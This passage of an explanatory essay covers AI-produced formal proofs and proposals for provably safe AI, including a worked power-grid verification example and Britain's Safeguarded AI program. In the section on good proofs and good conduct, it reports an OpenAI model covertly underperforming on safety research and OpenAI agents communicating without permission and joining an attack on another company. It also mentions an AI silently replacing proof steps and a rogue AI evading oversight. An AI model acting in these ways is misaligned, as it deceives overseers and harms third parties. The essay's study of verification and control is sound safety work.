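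Anthropic ruled out such mistakes by using a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, which people had carefully checked. The classification of finite simple groups had no such reference. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine the theorem's meaning, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a list, so it would be false if the list missed one. The proof is therefore good evidence that the list is complete, but weaker evidence that it has no extra entries, since those would not make the theorem false.

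OpenAI's release of October 6 shows that a paper and its Lean code may be only loosely connected. The company posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It withdrew three the next day because a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had been formalized.

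A complete formal proof would have exposed the error behind the withdrawals, but the withdrawals are weak evidence about whether papers with Lean code are more reliable than those without. The three withdrawn papers shared one mistake, and about 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper was more likely than not to fall in that group anyway.

Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result is right, either. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code did not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the file proved more. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* had the same weakness. In the site's audit of its own 26 Lean files, six checkers accepted every file,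 but thirteen statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may differ from the written argument. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 OpenAI agents found in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one written for people. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds if the code compiles, so it can repair or replace a bad step without telling anyone. The theorem is still proved, but readers can't take the Lean check as evidence that the written explanation is correct.

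People may also want to know why a theorem is true. Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein began a guide with the help of several AI systems. Its second version had 265 pages and still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Robinson had dropped the requirement that a person be able to grasp each inference. In this case, nobody could yet grasp the proof as a whole, though anyone with a large enough computer could check it.

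In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but worry about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think a badly managed effort would probably do lasting damage. One obvious danger is that millions of lines of later work could depend on definitions that nobody has read.

### Good proofs and good conduct

Before compiling the Fermat proof, Buzzard put it in an isolated environment, because code written by an AI could in theory delete his files. The kernel can check that a proof is valid, but not that the files containing it are safe to run or that the AI behaved well while writing them. Likewise, training on accepted proofs rewards a system for finding valid proofs but gives it no direct reason to be honest or to respect limits elsewhere.

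There is evidence that AI systems can reason well and still behave badly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that a large group of OpenAI agents had communicated without permission and that many had joined an attack on another company.

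Neither investigation was about theorem proving, so neither shows that better provers behave worse. But OpenAI's systems were producing major new mathematics in the same few months, which makes it hard to argue that good conduct comes automatically with mathematical ability. The checkers used for mathematics could not have caught either problem, because there was no formal statement of honest effort or acceptable behavior for them to check.

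The record in mathematics is more reassuring. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This may be because agents behave well, or only because they usually find it easier to write the proof than to find a bug.

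## Plans to prove AI safe since 2023

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed requiring an AI to supply a proof that an action is safe before any machine carries it out. The AI could be completely opaque, just as mathematicians can accept a theorem from a neural network they don't understand because a small program checks the proof. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan needed an AI that reasoned logically about its own code, whereas the newer plans only need a reliable way to block actions that come without a valid proof.

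In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the most ambitious proposal, which they called the only path to controllable general AI. They started from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. They wanted hardware that would run only programs with such proofs. They also wanted "provable contracts" that would make a drone, a DNA synthesizer or a factory check a proof before it acts.

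Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the design program would release a design only with a proof that it was safe for humans. The computer chips would run only certified AI, the laboratory's DNA synthesizer would not make the virus's DNA, and the drones would not take off. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

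Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the powerful programs in use would not be neural networks, and they knew this was controversial. In their plan, neural networks would discover algorithms, and other AI tools would turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code that a prover could handle. This keeps Yudkowsky's preference for a machine that people can analyze, but uses neural networks to do much of the building.

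They also argued that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. This is true if the checker is sound, though the false Collatz proof of 2026 shows that real checkers sometimes aren't. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specifications and AI to help make sure nothing was missing.

Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed making AI trustworthy through explicit reasoning. Their paper "Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" appeared in 2023, shortly before Lenat died. It lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, such as explaining its conclusions and weighing arguments for and against them. Lenat and Marcus complained that language models give plausible answers without a reliable record of the reasons. Cyc can show every step of a long argument and where each premise came from. They suggested combining the two,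 so that a language model would propose answers and new facts, and a system like Cyc would reject the false ones.

Language models have become much better at reasoning since then, but an auditable argument still makes it easier to find a bad premise.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals its name. Their co-authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts:

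- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, so it doesn't have to rule out harm completely. Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

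| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that human experts have fully checked | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The impressions of human judges | Handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
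| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Nobody is close to the strongest specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. They thought designers could mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of a machine's sensors and a rougher one of the people around it. The model of people could list a range of possible behavior instead of predicting what each person does, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for all of it.

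They expected AI to help write the model for complicated environments or learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) develops this idea by proposing agents that learn to predict their environment while building a simpler symbolic version of it for a verifier to use.

Dalrymple and colleagues considered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answered that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. These are good replies. They also argued, less convincingly, that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a dangerous AI might need only one plan that works, whereas a safety model has to cover every plan. The AI's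 knowledge might also be stored in its weights in a form nobody could audit.

### A controller for a power grid

Electricity grids are a natural place to try this. ARIA (2024), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, so even small improvements would be valuable. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project studies AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. It reports that a lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting one promising kind of learned controller.

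A much simpler case is a town that gets its electricity through one line and also has solar panels and a battery. Every half hour, a neural network decides how fast to discharge the battery. In the world model, the flow through the line equals demand minus solar power minus the battery's output. In the next half hour, demand will be between 80 and 110 megawatts (MW), and solar power between 5 and 15 MW. The battery holds 6 megawatt-hours (MWh). The specification is that the line never carries more than 100 MW and the battery always keeps at least 1 MWh for emergencies.

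For each action, the network must supply a certificate, which here is a short calculation of the worst case. The flow is highest when demand is greatest and there is the least sun.

| Proposed discharge | Highest possible flow | Energy left after half an hour | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW | 102 MW | 4.5 MWh | Reject |
| 5 MW | 100 MW | 3.5 MWh | Accept |
| 8 MW | 97 MW | 2 MWh | Accept |
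| 12 MW | 93 MW | 0 MWh | Reject |

The verifier doesn't need information about how the network chose a number. If the verifier rejects the action, a simple backup program takes over and discharges the battery at 5 MW.

But suppose the peak in demand lasts an hour. If the network chooses 8 MW, the battery has 2 MWh left after the first half hour. The second half hour also requires at least 5 MW, which would use 2.5 MWh. The network's first action had a valid certificate but left it with no safe action. A certificate for the whole hour would have ruled out 8 MW and allowed 5 MW. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited time and moving it to a safe state if nobody can verify it again. This makes the proofs easier, but somebody also has to prove that the system will still be able to reach the safe state.

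Some certificates cover an unlimited time. The British grid, for example, runs at about 50 hertz. Suppose that every second a controller removes at least half of any deviation from this frequency, while disturbances add at most 0.1 hertz. If the deviation is now at most 0.2 hertz, a second later it is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 hertz, so it can never exceed 0.2. The same argument fails for a limit of 0.1, because 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. Finding a suitable limit for a real grid is much harder, because thousands of quantities change at once. A neural network can search for one if a trusted program checks the result.

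None of this guarantees that the model is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a valid proof will meet its specification for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step lasts half an hour, a year has 17,520 steps. The guaranteed probability for the year is then about 98% if ε is one in a million, but 17% if it is one in ten thousand. The prover can't reduce ε, and people have to estimate it from experience.

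For example, a cheap nighttime tariff might lead thousands of people to charge their cars at once and push demand to 118 MW. With the battery at 5 MW and solar output at its lowest, the line would carry 108 MW. The proof would still be valid, but only for the town as it was before the tariff. A monitor could detect that demand had left the expected range and call the backup program, but here the backup would overload the line too.

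The specification also has a gap: if the controller can disconnect customers, it could protect the line by cutting off the hospital. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for Britain's research program, suggested a more general rule, which limits the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This rule doesn't protect the patients if doing nothing would have blacked out the whole town, because they would have been harmed anyway. The controller would then be allowed to cut off the hospital even if it could have cut off a shopping center instead.

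### What people can prove about the networks themselves

The battery's verifier checks each action separately. A proof in advance that a neural controller always removes half of any deviation has to cover the network's output for every possible input.

The best-developed methods do this for small ranges of input. Suppose a meter reading *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1. One hidden unit computes 2*x* − 1, another computes *x* − 0.5, and the output is the first minus the second. The first unit must be between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so the output must be between 0.2 and 0.8. This bound is correct but three times too wide, because the method ignores that both units rise together. The output simplifies to *x* − 0.5, which stays between 0.4 and 0.6. In a deep network, the extra width can accumulate layer by layer until the bound is useless.

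An exact method avoids this by checking the on and off cases of each unit separately. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to verify networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off, but Reluplex could skip nearly all of them. Later programs combine case-splitting with better bounds and can handle some image networks with millions of weights.

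Statistical methods work on larger networks. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues made many copies of a picture, added random noise to each, and took the network's most common answer. For an image classifier with about 25 million weights, they certified that 49% of test pictures would get the right label after any sufficiently small change. The certificates had a small chance of error because they relied on random samples. The largest permitted change, spread evenly over a typical picture, would alter each color value by only about a third of one step on a scale of 255.

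Proofs of this kind help against someone who tampers with a picture, but they don't show that the network will label new pictures correctly. Dalrymple notes that statements about inputs and outputs alone can't express any kind of physical safety.

In a 2024 paper on compact proofs, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They studied one-layer transformers, with several thousand weights each, that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. For four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are about 16.8 million inputs, and testing them all amounts to a very long proof. The researchers found shorter proofs by working out how the network uses attention to pick out the largest number and copy it. These proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network had. The weights contained small errors with no clear pattern, so a short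 proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues identified this as a major obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies more on replacing the network with readable code. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested a program that does this automatically for small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. It produced working Python code for 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 for which GPT-4 had failed to write a correct program. The researchers had looked for the simplest network that could learn each task. These networks were far simpler than a language model with hundreds of billions of weights, whose knowledge may not fit into any program short enough to read.

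### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Some people who like formal verification think its supporters promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds favored a mixture of approaches but thought many papers substantially overclaimed. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes this case in detail.

Dickson mainly argues, as Fetzer did in 1988, that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%, which would be well worth having but wouldn't guarantee a landing.

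Dickson argued that biology was far harder, because proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on the human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A simulation of the whole body would have to cover about 36 trillion cells, and it would also need data about their starting state. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

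Omohundro replied, much as Yudkowsky had in 2006, that engineers only need to verify systems they have designed to be verified. He gave the example of the world's roughly five million bridges, which rarely fall down, even though nobody simulates their atoms, because engineers have reliable rules for designing them. An AI could state those rules in Lean and supply a proof that its bridge follows them, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI.

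Another participant objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not withstand a powerful adversary. He thought this was the reason to prove that a system resists every attack available to a given class of adversaries. But somebody would have to describe that class, and a clever attacker would look for something the description left out.

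Omohundro also said that the near-term plan was more modest than Dickson thought. It was mainly about software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and did not require a proof that a DNA sequence is safe. This plan is reasonable, but the larger one Dickson had in mind did come from the 2023 paper, which described AI that would release only biochemical designs provably safe for humans.

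Dickson was less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues. As one reader pointed out, their examples include a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can compare each order with the list without simulating a body. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed a more ambitious system that would verify whether the risk from any sequence stays below a limit, and Dickson's objection to that system is still strong.

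The same problem arises even when only software is involved. A programmer in the discussion thought it was realistic to prove that a program has no buffer overflows, a common type of security hole. But the program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that database, including the bug, and of every other system the program might reach.

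Neither Dickson nor Omohundro thought that finding proofs was the main difficulty. Dickson accepted that AI would help with that part. Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD, and he was right to take them seriously. But the AI-written proofs of 2026 don't resolve Dickson's doubt that people could write an accurate model of the world and an adequate definition of harm, because mathematicians choose the definitions and axioms they start from.

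Young makes a similar distinction in a more recent theoretical paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, which argues that specifying correct behavior has fundamental limits. Young shows that even a simplified form of checking one's own meaning is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. Chip designers solve many NP-complete problems every day, so this result alone is not a serious practical obstacle. An incomplete description of what people want is harder to deal with, because a faster computer doesn't help.

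Another problem is AI that never asks for permission. One reader imagined an AI that builds its own factories underground or in space, beyond the reach of any provable contract. Omohundro called this potentially a huge problem. His long-term design requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the most dangerous.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

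ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program is the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, was its first director. The 2024 plan proposed a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI act only within agreed limits. General-purpose AI models would help experts describe the world and specify what counts as safe. The models would also search for certificates and train controllers that were easy to verify.

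The program would build a mathematical framework in which people and AI could develop and combine many languages for describing the world. Dalrymple did not want to revive symbolic AI. He thought its pioneers had been wrong to imagine that people could write such a language by hand.

Dalrymple also hoped the plan would persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees until the world was well defended against rogue AI. In his simplified model, each of them could rationally choose this if the others did too, provided it took less than 15 years and still yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

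ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit for the machine learning work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA also chose nine teams to develop applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

The machine-learning part ended before its main phase began, when ARIA canceled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway, so he would probably have rejected all the applicants.

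ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, such as power grids, but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program had hoped to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but they had done so. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

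In May 2026, Ammann published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. It moved the £18 million to tools that help large groups of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. The first application would be cybersecurity. In an earlier American program, software that included the verified seL4 kernel had withstood determined attacks on real machines, among them a helicopter that could carry a crew.

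ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the continuing call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) had set out the program's original research area. In August 2026, ARIA moved the program to a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, alongside a program called Scaling Trust. The move didn't affect any active funding.

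ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not the difficulty of modeling the physical world. Still, cybersecurity avoids some of the problems that Dickson described. The rules for which messages a firewall lets through can be stated exactly, and the program doesn't need a general definition of harm or a model of the human body. But a verified firewall only protects one target against hostile AI. It doesn't show that any AI is safe, which was closer to the gatekeeper's purpose.

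Power grids and medical devices remain later possibilities in the new plan, although the program is due to end in 2027. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the program studies how people can audit them. One of her open questions is whether the AI models meant to write the proofs will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.
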